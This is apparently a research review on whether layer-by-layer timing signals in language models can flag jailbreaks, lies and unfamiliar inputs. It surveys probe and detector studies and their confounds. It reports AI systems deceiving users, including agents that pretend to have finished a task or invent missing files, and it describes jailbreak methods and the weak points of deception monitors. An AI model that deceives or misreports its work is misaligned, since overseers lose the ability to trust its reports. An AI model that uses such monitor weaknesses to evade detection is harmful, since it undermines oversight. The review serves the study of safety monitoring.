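*What Intermediate Layers Know* measures timing as position in the text. At eight layers of each model, the researchers applied the logit lens to every token of the prompt and calculated the entropy of the decoded prediction. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many words. They then measured whether entropy tended to rise or fall over the course of the prompt.

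Their most successful score, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If the typical direction is down and the entropies are 6, 5, 5.5, 4 and 3, then three of the four steps go down and the score is 0.75. The typical direction was down in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but up in Gemma-7B. The method trains no classifier, but it needs some labelled prompts to find each model's typical direction.

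The researchers paired three collections of harmful prompts with two collections of harmless ones. At a layer about two thirds of the way up, monotonicity had a mean AUROC of 0.941 in Llama, 0.941 in Qwen and 0.759 in Gemma. When they switched to harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in topic and wording, the means fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436.

They attribute the fall to overlap between the two kinds of prompt, but overlap alone would give an AUROC near 0.5. In Llama, the AUROC against StrongREJECT, one of the harmful collections, was 0.090, which means the harmless prompt scored as more harmful than the harmful one in 91% of pairs. Something other than harm must have separated the two collections.

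Prompt length is a plausible confounder. Suppose entropy falls over the first ten tokens, as the subject becomes clear, and then fluctuates. A 12-token prompt would show an almost steady decline, while a 200-token prompt would show hardly any trend. Short prompts would look harmful regardless of their content. The JailbreakBench examples in the paper are all single short sentences.

Another of the paper's results suggests that the signal may reflect length or word choice. In Llama, the highest entropy at any position in layer 0 had a mean AUROC of 0.930 on the original collections, almost as good as monotonicity at layer 22. At layer 0, the model has barely begun to process the prompt. The maximum also depends directly on length, because extra tokens can raise it but never lower it. The researchers leave comparisons with length, wording and topic to future work, so the 0.941 may have little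 to do with harmful intent.

The signal is also less specific to the middle layers than the paper's title suggests. Monotonicity in Llama reached 0.931 at layer 4, peaked at 0.947 at layer 26 and was 0.865 at the last layer. In Qwen, it was 0.929 at the last layer. Some other trend measures did work better in the middle layers, especially in Gemma.

The experiment mostly tests whether entropy trends can distinguish collections of harmful requests from collections of everyday ones, so calling it jailbreak detection overstates what it tests. The harmful collections consist largely of direct requests, without the added text that makes a prompt a jailbreak, and the researchers did not check whether any prompt produced a harmful reply. The Llama and Gemma versions were also base models, which have not had the chat training that teaches a model to refuse.

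### The depth at which a prompt looks harmful

A third group of studies tracks how harmful a prompt looks from layer to layer. An unusual rise or fall could be a timing signal, although these studies measure neither arrival nor settling.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* uses a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, the detector (MTK) sorts all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt's final-token vector and records the rank of the nearest harmless one. If the 40 closest prompts are malicious and the next is harmless, the rank is 41. In practice, MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts to reduce the effect of outliers.

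The published curves are for AutoDAN, the attack that surrounds a request with fluent text. Prompts are hard to tell apart in layers 0–9. The jailbreaks are closest to malicious prompts around layers 16–20 and move towards harmless ones after about layer 22. A timing monitor could look for this rise and fall in similarity to malicious prompts.

MTK itself doesn't depend on it, because an isolation forest ignores the order of the layers. It could flag a prompt that looks malicious at every layer just as easily. The detector worked well, with a mean AUROC of 0.940 across ten attacks and four models, but this doesn't show that the rise and fall was what made it work. On GCG, its true-positive rate depended heavily on how many false alarms the operator would accept:

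| False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 2.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 95% |

If one in every 10,000 requests were an attack, MTK at the 1% setting would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every 74 attacks it caught. At 0.1%, it would raise about 1,000 for every 19 caught.

MTK did much better than entropy trends on harmless prompts that look harmful. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, it flagged only 2% of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that chat models often refuse. However, a quarter of the harmless prompts in its reference bank also came from OR-Bench, so the bank contained examples similar to the test prompts.

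The malicious examples had a similar overlap, since the test jailbreaks started from requests in the AdvBench collection, which also supplied about a third of the malicious bank. This overlap probably doesn't account for the whole result. When the researchers took the malicious examples from a different collection, the AUROC on Llama-2-7B was between 0.818 and 0.929, depending on the harmless examples. They did not test harmless requests inside jailbreak-style text, so MTK may still be detecting the style of the added text.

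In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. They trained probes at every layer of five models to separate harmful requests from safe ones, then applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak. Most jailbreaks looked safe to the probes in roughly the first ten layers. In Llama-2-7B, three attacks (DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon) looked safe at every layer, so a final-token probe would miss them. AutoDAN and PAIR looked safe early and harmful by the final layers.

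So AutoDAN prompts look more harmless in the deeper layers in one study and more harmful in the other. The early probe results may mean little, because the probes in Llama-2-7B approached 99% accuracy only from around layer 10. The two measures can also give different results for the same vector, because a vector with many harmless neighbours may still lie on the harmful side of a probe's boundary.

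The outcome of the attack could also affect the curve. In one AutoDAN example, the model began by refusing and complied later in the reply. The final layers would plausibly look harmful when the next word belongs to a refusal, so prompts that produced immediate compliance might have given a different curve. A monitoring rule may therefore need to treat a rise in the harm signal as a warning for some measures and samples of attacks, and a fall as a warning for others.

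The logit lens, which He, Wang and colleagues also used on Llama-2-7B, comes closer to measuring when the prediction settles. For safe prompts, the decoded words were affirmative from about layer 18. For a PAIR prompt, refusal words persisted from the middle layers to the last. In a GCG example, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the top five words, and affirmative words were clearly ahead only in the last few layers. Having both kinds of words near the top might delay settling, but these are individual examples, and the study does not report settling layers.

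They also identified two attention heads in Llama-2-7B that matter for the choice between complying and refusing. The values below are scaled so that 1 is the compliance head's average on safe prompts and the refusal head's average on harmful ones:

| Prompt | Compliance head (layer 26) | Refusal head (layer 21) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful, no jailbreak | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
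| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He, Wang and colleagues conclude that every kind of jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal, but GCG and PAIR hardly did so in this model. These two attacks activated both heads strongly, a combination that neither safe prompts nor plain harmful ones produced. A monitor could look for that combination, but it would compare the strength of two signals at fixed layers, not their timing. It would also probably miss DeepInception, which looks almost the same as a safe prompt.

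The importance of depth also varies between models. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) found that stopping at an intermediate layer protected Llama-3-8B substantially from GCG but protected Llama-2-7B much less.

The only evidence here from a larger model is a small test by one person. Hoffend (2025), a student, ran 300 sets of three prompts through Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. Each set had a base question, a harmful or jailbreak variant, and a paraphrase of the base question. At each layer, Hoffend calculated

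S = d(base, variant) − d(base, paraphrase)

where d is the cosine distance between the vectors at the last position, after a single forced space. Subtracting the second distance is meant to remove differences due only to rewording. For ordinary harmful questions, S peaked at layers 75–77 and fell by 6–13% before the output. For the 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%.

A timing monitor would need a shift like this one, where the peak comes about ten layers early. But in the one published jailbreak example, the base question asks how to break into a car, and the variant asks the same question after a fake system message, so the distance measures the effect of that message. The distance may fall near the top simply because the last layers prepare the next word, and two prompts that lead to similar opening words should have similar vectors there.

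Hoffend acknowledges that formatting could explain the result and suggests the right control, putting the same kind of fake system message before a question about baking bread. Without that control, we can't tell from the curves whether the result is due to the jailbreaks or their unusual formatting.

### Harmless controls for a fair test

A fair test needs to vary the request and the added text separately. Suppose that researchers measured these average settling layers (the figures are invented):

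| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---:|---:|
| No added text | 20 | 22 |
| Jailbreak text | 25 | 28 |

Jailbreaks and ordinary prompts differ by eight layers. Adding jailbreak text to a harmless request accounts for five of these, and making the request harmful without a jailbreak accounts for two. Only one layer comes from combining these changes. The studies of MTK and *JailbreakScope* compare jailbreaks with prompts from the top row, so they can't separate these effects.

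The bottom-left group is the most important one to add, but it isn't enough by itself. Harmless traffic can resemble a jailbreak in many ways:

| Harmless control | Example | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak text around a harmless request | A role-play jailbreak that asks for a bread recipe | The added text alone changes the timing |
| Random text of the same length | A question about tides followed by 20 unrelated words | Length or strange wording |
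| Forceful harmless instruction | An urgent order to start with a French greeting | Tone |
| Harmless question on a dangerous topic | Which cleaning products are unsafe to mix? | Topic or alarming words |
| Ordinary fiction, role play and code | A burglary scene for a novel | Style |
| Long document with a short request | A contract followed by "List the deadlines" | Length and the position of the request |
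| Discussion of a jailbreak | A teacher asks why a quoted jailbreak is manipulative | The words of an attack without an attempt to use it |
| Less common language or encoding | A recipe in Zulu | An unfamiliar form of text |

Each control should have about as many tokens as its matching jailbreak, and the test should use the chat version of the model with its normal template. Researchers should use separate data to choose the layer and the direction of the expected shift. The final test should include kinds of jailbreaks that they did not use to develop the score, since a detector may learn the phrases of one attack.

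Evaluations need to report the false-positive rate separately for each control. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of 9,000 everyday prompts and 60% of 1,000 role-play prompts. Its overall false-positive rate is 7.8%, which hides how unusable the monitor is for people who write fiction.

The positive cases should include failed attacks and plain harmful requests. The plain requests would show whether the score responds to harm without a jailbreak. A score that responds only to the text a jailbreak adds could still be useful against gibberish suffixes, which ordinary users have little reason to write, but it would mostly produce false alarms for role play or code.

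## Testing the signal on deception

Jailbreaks add unusual text to a prompt, but a lie can follow an ordinary question and read like an honest answer. The text may then give a monitor no evidence of the lie.

### What counts as a lie

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. An error is a false statement that the model doesn't know is false. Suppose that a user asks for the capital of Australia and gets the answer "Sydney":

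| Case | What the model believes | Why it answers "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The capital is Sydney | It has the fact wrong |
| Instructed lie | The capital is Canberra | The prompt tells it to lie |
| Uninstructed lie | The capital is Canberra | It has some reason to mislead, such as a sale to make |

A detector of wrong answers would flag all three, while a detector of instructions to lie would miss the uninstructed case, which matters most in real use.

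The hard part is establishing what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: the prompt clearly states the fact, the model gives the right answer when nothing pushes it to lie, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to call the sky green may sincerely believe it or may produce the words by reflex, and neither would be a lie. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

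### An instructed lie, layer by layer

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, lies when instructed to. In a typical prompt, they told the model to deceive the user and asked it to name the capital of Australia in one word.

They first used the logit lens at each position near the end of the prompt. At the question mark, the late layers favoured "Canberra". At one of the template tokens after it, their top prediction shifted between wrong cities such as "Sydney" and "Perth", and at the final token the model chose "Melbourne". The answer therefore changed across positions as well as layers, so a monitor that measured only the final token's settling layer might miss the switch from truth to lie.

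To find out which steps the lie needed, they set the output of chosen parts of the model to zero or blocked attention between chosen positions. They averaged the results over 200 examples. A language model graded each reply on a ten-point scale, with the truth at the bottom and a convincing lie at the top.

| What they removed | Layers where this hurt lying most |
|---|---:|
| Multilayer perceptrons at the template tokens | about 1–15 |
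| The template tokens' attention to the subject ("Australia") | about 10 |
| The template tokens' attention to the intent ("lie") | about 11–12 |
| All attention output at the final token | about 13 |

The tests at the template tokens covered five consecutive layers at a time, so their layer numbers are approximate. The final-token test covered one layer at a time. Together, the tests suggest that the template tokens collect the subject and the instruction, combine them, and pass the result to the final token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar structure at later layers, roughly 13 to 23.

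As a control, Huan and colleagues removed the same multilayer perceptrons, and the attention output at the template tokens, when the model answered truthfully. This had little effect. They conclude that the model uses template tokens as a scratchpad specifically for lying.

That conclusion goes too far. The honest prompts were plain questions, and the late layers already favoured the right answer at the question mark. The lying prompts also required the model to combine the question with an instruction. A control could require this too, such as "Name an Australian city that isn't the capital", to which "Melbourne" is an honest answer. Without such a control, the results don't rule out that the model uses the scratchpad to follow awkward instructions in general. The published controls also leave out the final token, so they don't show whether that token reads from the template tokens near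 layer 13 when the model is honest.

The evidence that a few attention heads matter is stronger. Huan and colleagues searched all 1,024 heads for the one whose removal reduced lying most, then repeatedly added the head that helped most in combination with those already removed. They used questions that the model rarely got wrong by accident and almost always lied about when told to. With 12 heads removed, the model gave wrong answers no more often when told to lie than it ordinarily did by accident. When told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, the unmodified model called him a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon.

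Someone could build a monitor that watches those heads. Huan and colleagues computed a "lying signal" from the model's internal vectors, but they did not measure how many lies it would catch or how many honest answers it would flag.

### The layer and the route

Layer 13 alone would be a poor signal of lying. In closely related Llama models, the final token receives the numbers in a sum at layers 15 and 16, only two or three layers later. The studies used different interventions, though, since Huan and colleagues looked for a layer that the model needs and Mamidanna and colleagues looked for layers that are sufficient. The full model also needs layer 13 for one form of subtraction, so an arrival there could indicate either a lie or a subtraction.

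The depth at which an answer becomes readable doesn't distinguish lies from honest answers either. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on the final token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". Their accuracy peaked around layer 14 under every kind of instruction.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) compares an honest answer, a successful lie and a failed attempt to lie about the same statement, and finds that the paths of the model's internal vectors through the layers separate from about layer 9. The failed lie resembled the successful one along one direction in the model's internal space and the honest answer along another, which suggests that a model represents the instruction to lie separately from the lie itself. A classifier given the vectors' positions along three such directions at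 every layer told the three cases apart with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The classifier used these positions rather than the layer at which the paths separated.

The route that information takes to the final token looks like a more promising signal than the layer. For bare sums, the numbers can go straight to the final token, whereas in the lying study the subject and the intent went through the template tokens first. A monitor could use Ferrando and Voita's method to estimate, from one ordinary run, how much of the final token's attention output comes from the template tokens at each layer.

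However, the bare sums had no chat template between the numbers and the final token, so the difference in route may come from the format. The gibberish suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied also work through the template tokens. Heavy use of this route could indicate a lie, a jailbreak or just a complicated request.

### When written reasoning commits to a lie

For models that reason in writing before they answer, another way to measure timing is to find the sentence at which a lie becomes likely. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) gave four such models five tasks in which deception gives an advantage, without instructing them to deceive. In one, a player puts cards face down and announces their rank. In another, a seller answers questions about a used car with hidden defects. The rules of each task determine which replies count as deceptive, so nobody has to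 judge the model's intentions.

To locate the commitment, they cut the reasoning after sentence k and had the model continue from there 50 times:

p(k) = deceptive continuations / 50

Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k − 1)

A rise of more than 0.3 in the deception rate marks a commitment to deceive, and a fall of more than 0.3 marks a commitment to honesty. If 12 of the 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 33 are deceptive after it, the rate rises from 24% to 66%, and that sentence is a commitment point. The standard error of Δ is at most about 0.1, so a change of 0.3 at any one sentence is unlikely to be noise. To save computation, Merrill and Srivastava tested only about 15 sentences per trace, concentrating on the stretch where the rate rose most.

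The table gives the share of traces with a commitment point and how far through the reasoning the first one fell on average:

| Model | Deceptive traces with one | Position | Honest traces with one | Position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
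| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

Position does not work as a general warning sign of deception. It was almost the same for deceptive and honest traces in both Qwen models, earlier for deceptive traces in the Llama model, and later in GPT-OSS-20B. Even within the Llama model, the order depended on the task. When guiding someone through a maze, the model committed to deception 48% of the way through the trace and to honesty 67% of the way through. When selling a car, the figures were 57% and 45%.

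In three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no commitment point. The likelihood of deception may have risen gradually, or it may have been so high from the start that it couldn't rise by 0.3.

The labels for one task, the maze, also mix lies with errors. Any move off the shortest path counts as deception, even if the model misread the map. In Qwen-7B, 82% of this task's deceptive traces had a commitment point, the highest share in the study.

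A live monitor couldn't run hundreds of continuations for every reply, so it would have to predict commitment from a single run. Merrill and Srivastava trained predictors on four tasks and tested them on the fifth. Predictors that used only the words performed near chance, with AUROCs of 0.47–0.54. Those that used attention reached 0.64–0.73, and adding activations raised the best result to 0.755. The most useful attention features described how strongly the model attended to the current sentence compared with earlier text, and how this changed from one sentence to the next. These changes are a kind of timing signal, and they carried over to new tasks better than vocabulary did. But an AUROC near 0.7 is too low for an alarm that checks every sentence.

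In longer tasks, a model's internal vectors may signal deception well before it occurs. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied an agent built on Qwen3-14B that ran into obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agent could report the problem or pretend to have finished, for example by inventing the file. They identified the first step that showed which it would do, and trained a detector on the model's internal vectors from earlier steps only.

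The detector predicted deception with an AUROC of 0.894. When the seven steps before the decisive one were also withheld, a detector trained on the remaining steps reached 0.904. But this test is only possible on runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one, so the two figures may describe different sets of runs. When steps were counted from the start of the task, the average AUROC rose from 0.512 at the earliest point to 0.800 after ten steps. The signal builds up as the agent works, so a monitor that checked only the first prompt would probably miss it.

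### Probes on lies nobody asked for

A timing signal would have to compete with deception probes, whose record is mixed. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe, often called the Apollo probe, caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues corrected a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2%. They also note that such probes did little better than chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark of prompted and trained lies.

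Since then, researchers have compared instructed lies with lies that the prompt doesn't request:

- Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They kept only denials in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew better.
- Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a probe on replies to awkward questions, with and without a prompt to deceive.
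- Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a fact and an incentive to hide it.
- Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained larger probes on 152,980 examples and tested them on agents told to carry out a secret task, and on trained denials of hidden goals.
- Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used no activations. They asked the model how likely its own answer was to be correct and treated a low figure as a sign of deception.

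The models and tasks differ, so the AUROCs are best compared within a row:

| Detector | Instructed | Not requested in the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Apollo probe (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on a "did you lie?" question (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Middle-layer probe (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues) | near 1.0 | near 0.5 |
| Probe on reply tokens (Luikham) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
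| Multi-layer probes (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.91 (median) |
| Self-reported belief (Asad and colleagues) | up to 0.99 | up to 0.89 |

Every detector did worse on uninstructed lies, but the size of the drop varies greatly. Some of that variation may come from the labels. In one example from Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, the probe gave the "truthful" and "deceptive" replies the same lie probability of 0.09. Both replies included an admission that explosives had passed through the company's checks, so it's hard to see why only one was labeled a lie. The study's sample of uninstructed lies was also small.

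A badly placed threshold can also make a monitor fail. The Apollo probe's threshold was set on ordinary replies, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones, which is close to chance. Its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, so the threshold was in the wrong place. A timing monitor calibrated on everyday traffic could fail in the same way even if timing carried a signal.

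The larger probes, which read six layers at once, show that a better detector can recover much of the loss. Seven of the eight models with hidden goals came from Cooney and colleagues. After each denial, the researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". But the model's own probabilities for the two answers did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe, so asking the question may matter more than reading the activations.

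A probe's score also depends on which tokens it reads. Luikham's probe scored 0.98 on the tokens of an uninstructed lie but only 0.60 at the last token of the prompt, where Huan and colleagues found the final stage of an instructed lie. Luikham also computed a direction from the vectors at that last token and used it to push the model towards honesty. This turned 86% of the model's fabricated answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions. The number of fabricated answers was small, but the result suggests that the vectors at a position can influence a lie before a simple probe can detect it there.

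### What a timing test on uninstructed lies would need

Suppose the same prompt leads to a lie in some replies and the truth in others. The model's computation up to the end of the prompt is identical in both cases, because token selection is the only random step. An arrival or settling layer measured before the reply therefore cannot distinguish the lies from the truthful replies. It can at most indicate how likely the prompt is to produce a lie. Timing can differ only after the replies have diverged, and by then a text monitor also has text to check.

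A good test would collect both honest and deceptive replies to each prompt. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues did something similar. They kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten tries, added a hint pointing to another answer, and sampled up to 16 replies to get one that followed the hint and one that didn't. However, a model can follow a hint because it treats the hint as evidence, without being deceptive, so it would be safer to use an incentive to mislead.

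Researchers would also have to check what the model believes in the same context as the suspected lie. One of the models with hidden goals learned to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. A probe flagged 94% of these denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" in its hidden goal in that setting. If so, those denials weren't lies, and a timing monitor shouldn't flag them.

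The test should compare timing at the word that makes the claim false, such as "Melbourne" given as the capital of Australia, because nouns settle later than function words whether or not the claim is true. The controls should include the same word in an honest answer, in a story and in an innocent mistake. If "Melbourne" has the same timing when the user asks for any Australian city except the capital, the signal comes from avoiding the obvious answer rather than from lying.

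Finally, researchers should compare the timing score with the model's own estimate of whether its answer is correct. Getting that estimate requires no access to the layers, but Asad and colleagues found that it can fail on models trained to give false answers after a hidden trigger. Some of those models rated their false answers as very likely true, so they would be useful for testing whether timing can reveal anything that asking the model can't.

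## Testing the signal on unfamiliar inputs

Some inputs are unlike anything the model's developer planned for, though they are neither attacks nor likely to make the model lie. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution. For example, an assistant that answers questions about phone bills might get a chemistry problem. A warning would be useful because the model's answer is less likely to be reliable.

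Much of the work on detecting unfamiliar inputs from intermediate layers comes from image classification, and it uses depth in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some detectors work at whichever layer best separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. If that is layer 5, the detector measures how unusual each input's vector is at layer 5. A timing detector would instead use the settling layer as the score, so an input that settles at layer 27 would score differently from one that settles at layer 20. Even if layer 5 separates the inputs best, unfamiliar inputs could settle early or late.

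### Choosing the layer to examine

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) argued in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* that the last layers of an image classifier are poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Training shapes those layers to separate the known classes from one another, not from everything else. At each layer, they fitted a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples. They used one collection of unfamiliar images to find the layer where this method made the fewest errors.

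In a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the thirteenth residual layer worked best. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector wrongly accepted 7.9% of images from TinyImageNet, a more varied collection, compared with 36.2% for a detector that used only the classifier's final confidence.

The best layer in that ResNet was the same for four collections of unfamiliar images. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the best layer in VGG-16, another image classifier, depended on the images. Layer 5 was best for detecting photos of house numbers, and the last layer was best for photos of scenes. They therefore fitted a detector at every layer and used the highest score. Across five unfamiliar collections, this gave an average AUROC of 0.94,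 compared with 0.92 for the single-layer method. When the familiar images came from 100 classes instead of ten, the figures were 0.86 and 0.74. Simpler methods did better in some cases, mostly on scenes.

The alarm depends on how high the top score is, not on which layer produced it. The highest-scoring layer differs from image to image. Detectors in the early layers mostly caught odd colours and textures, while those in the last layers caught odd objects and scenes, so the layer reflects what is strange about the image rather than when the prediction settled. *MOOD* (2021) also places detectors at several depths, partly so that the network can stop early and save computation.

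Researchers make the same kind of choice in language models. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) tested how well a classifier could predict whether Mistral-7B's answers were correct, and found that the classifier worked best on average at layer 17 of 32. This helps in deciding where to place a probe, but the classifier reads every question at the same layer and detects wrong answers rather than unfamiliar questions.

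### Early exit in outlier detectors for tables

The most recent study of this kind, *When Less Compute Is More* (Zhou and Akoglu, September 2026), examined three pretrained models that process tables rather than text. Each model receives a set of reference rows and scores new rows by how unusual they are. Zhou and Akoglu stopped each model at every possible layer and recorded how well it detected outliers.

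Knowing the best layer for each table in advance would raise the average AUROC by 4.7–7.3% over running the whole model, depending on the model. These are the results on the 690 tables of OddBench, one of their three real-world benchmarks:

| Model | All layers | Best layer for each table | Automatic rule | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OutFormer (10 layers) | 0.740 | 0.802 | 0.761 | 34% |
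| ICLAD (12 layers) | 0.769 | 0.809 | 0.776 | 18% |
| TACTIC (12 layers) | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.747 | 18% |

Some of the gain in the third column probably comes from luck, since the best of ten or twelve noisy results will tend to beat the last layer's even if no layer is better. The automatic rule doesn't have this advantage. It is a small network, trained on synthetic tables, that decides when to stop and which of the computed layers to use. Across the three benchmarks, it recovered 18–45% of the possible gain in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and none in the ninth.

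The best layer varied a lot from table to table. On real tables, it averaged about layer 6 in OutFormer, 7 to 8 in ICLAD and 9 to 10 in TACTIC. Using the same layer for every table achieved little of the gain. In OutFormer, the best fixed layer raised the AUROC on OddBench only from 0.740 to 0.746.

Zhou and Akoglu trace much of the gain to outliers among the reference rows. Suppose a fraudulent payment has a near copy in the reference set. The copy makes the payment look normal, and the deeper layers rely more on such close neighbours. When they planted near copies of outliers among OutFormer's reference rows, the copies' influence grew with depth, and the loss in AUROC tracked that growth almost exactly. When the reference set contained outliers at their natural rate, the gain from the best layer rose to 13–21%.

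A language-model monitor could have a similar problem if attacks slip into its reference traffic. In this study, though, all the rows of a table share the same exit layer, so it can't serve as a timing score for picking out unusual rows.

### When internal classifiers disagree

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, came closer to using settling as a score. They attached six small classifiers to an image classifier, at points between about 15% and 90% of the way through its computation. Each one predicts the class from the layers below it, much as a lens decodes a language model's intermediate vectors. Their confusion score measures how far these predictions are from the final one:

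confusion(x) = Σᵢ ‖F(x) − Fᵢ(x)‖₁

Here F(x) is the final list of class probabilities, Fᵢ(x) is the list from internal classifier i, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The result is then converted into a z-score, with the training images as the reference.

Suppose that the first two internal classifiers are certain of "cat", while the other four and the final one are certain of "dog". Each internal classifier that disagrees with the final one adds 2, so the raw score is 4. If instead only the last two internal classifiers are certain of "cat", the raw score is still 4, even though the prediction settles only at the end. The score therefore tends to rise when predictions settle late, but it measures how many layers disagreed, regardless of which layers they were.

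The confusion score predicted errors well. In VGG-16, on photos from 200 classes, the normalised score averaged −0.29 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 5.5% of the wrong answers had less confusion than the average right answer, while 24% had more final confidence than the average right answer. The intermediate predictions therefore helped detect mistakes that the final probabilities alone would have missed. However, the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment didn't test the score on unfamiliar inputs.

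Kaya and colleagues also examined a network with a hidden trigger. A small white square in the corner of any photo made it answer "dog". On photos with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the output. The trigger overrode the correct answer in roughly the last 40% of the computation. This fits the preliminary finding of Min and colleagues that backdoors in language models cause their largest anomalies in later layers.

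The researchers used this to repair the answer. When they let the network stop as soon as an internal classifier was at least 80% confident, accuracy on the triggered photos rose to 84%, and the share labelled "dog" fell from 98% to 17%. (A tenth of the photos in CIFAR-10 show dogs anyway.)

An alarm would be harder to build, because late reversals also happen on inputs without a trigger. On the 200-class photos, VGG-16's final answer was right 59% of the time, but at least one of its classifiers was right 75% of the time. So for about one ordinary photo in six, a classifier at an earlier depth was right but the final answer was wrong.

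### Scoring movement through the layers

For text, the closest work scores how much a model's internal vectors change from layer to layer. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) develops such a score for maths problems. Different maths questions often lead to similar-looking answers, so a detector that examines only the final vectors has little information for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

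They first fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 360 simple arithmetic word problems, which defined what was familiar. Their TV Score (for "trajectory volatility") works as follows:

1. Run the model on a problem and average the vectors of its answer's tokens at each layer l, which gives yₗ.
2. Compute f(yₗ), the squared Mahalanobis distance between yₗ and the familiar problems' vectors at that layer.
3. Take the change in this distance from each layer to the next.
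4. Average the sizes of those changes over all L steps:

S = (1/L) Σₗ | f(yₗ) − f(yₗ₋₁) |

If the distances at four successive layers are 2, 3, 3 and 4, the changes are 1, 0 and 1, and the score is 0.67. Distances of 2, 6, 1 and 8 give changes of 4, 5 and 7, and a score of 5.33. An answer whose distance is 10 at every layer scores 0, even though it is always far from normal.

The test used two groups of unfamiliar problems: competition maths, which is far from the training problems, and other collections of school-level word problems, which are near. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their score with five baselines that also needed no unfamiliar examples for training. The table gives the AUROCs:

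| Score | Llama2-7B, far | Llama2-7B, near | GPT2-XL, far | GPT2-XL, near |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of the top choice | 0.787 | 0.601 | 0.705 | 0.671 |
| Variation when parts of the network are randomly switched off | 0.686 | 0.523 | 0.662 | 0.635 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds the text) | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
| Distance of the input's vectors from normal | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
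| Distance of the output's vectors from normal | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| TV Score | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |
| TV Score with smoothing | 0.933 | 0.570 | 0.965 | 0.942 |

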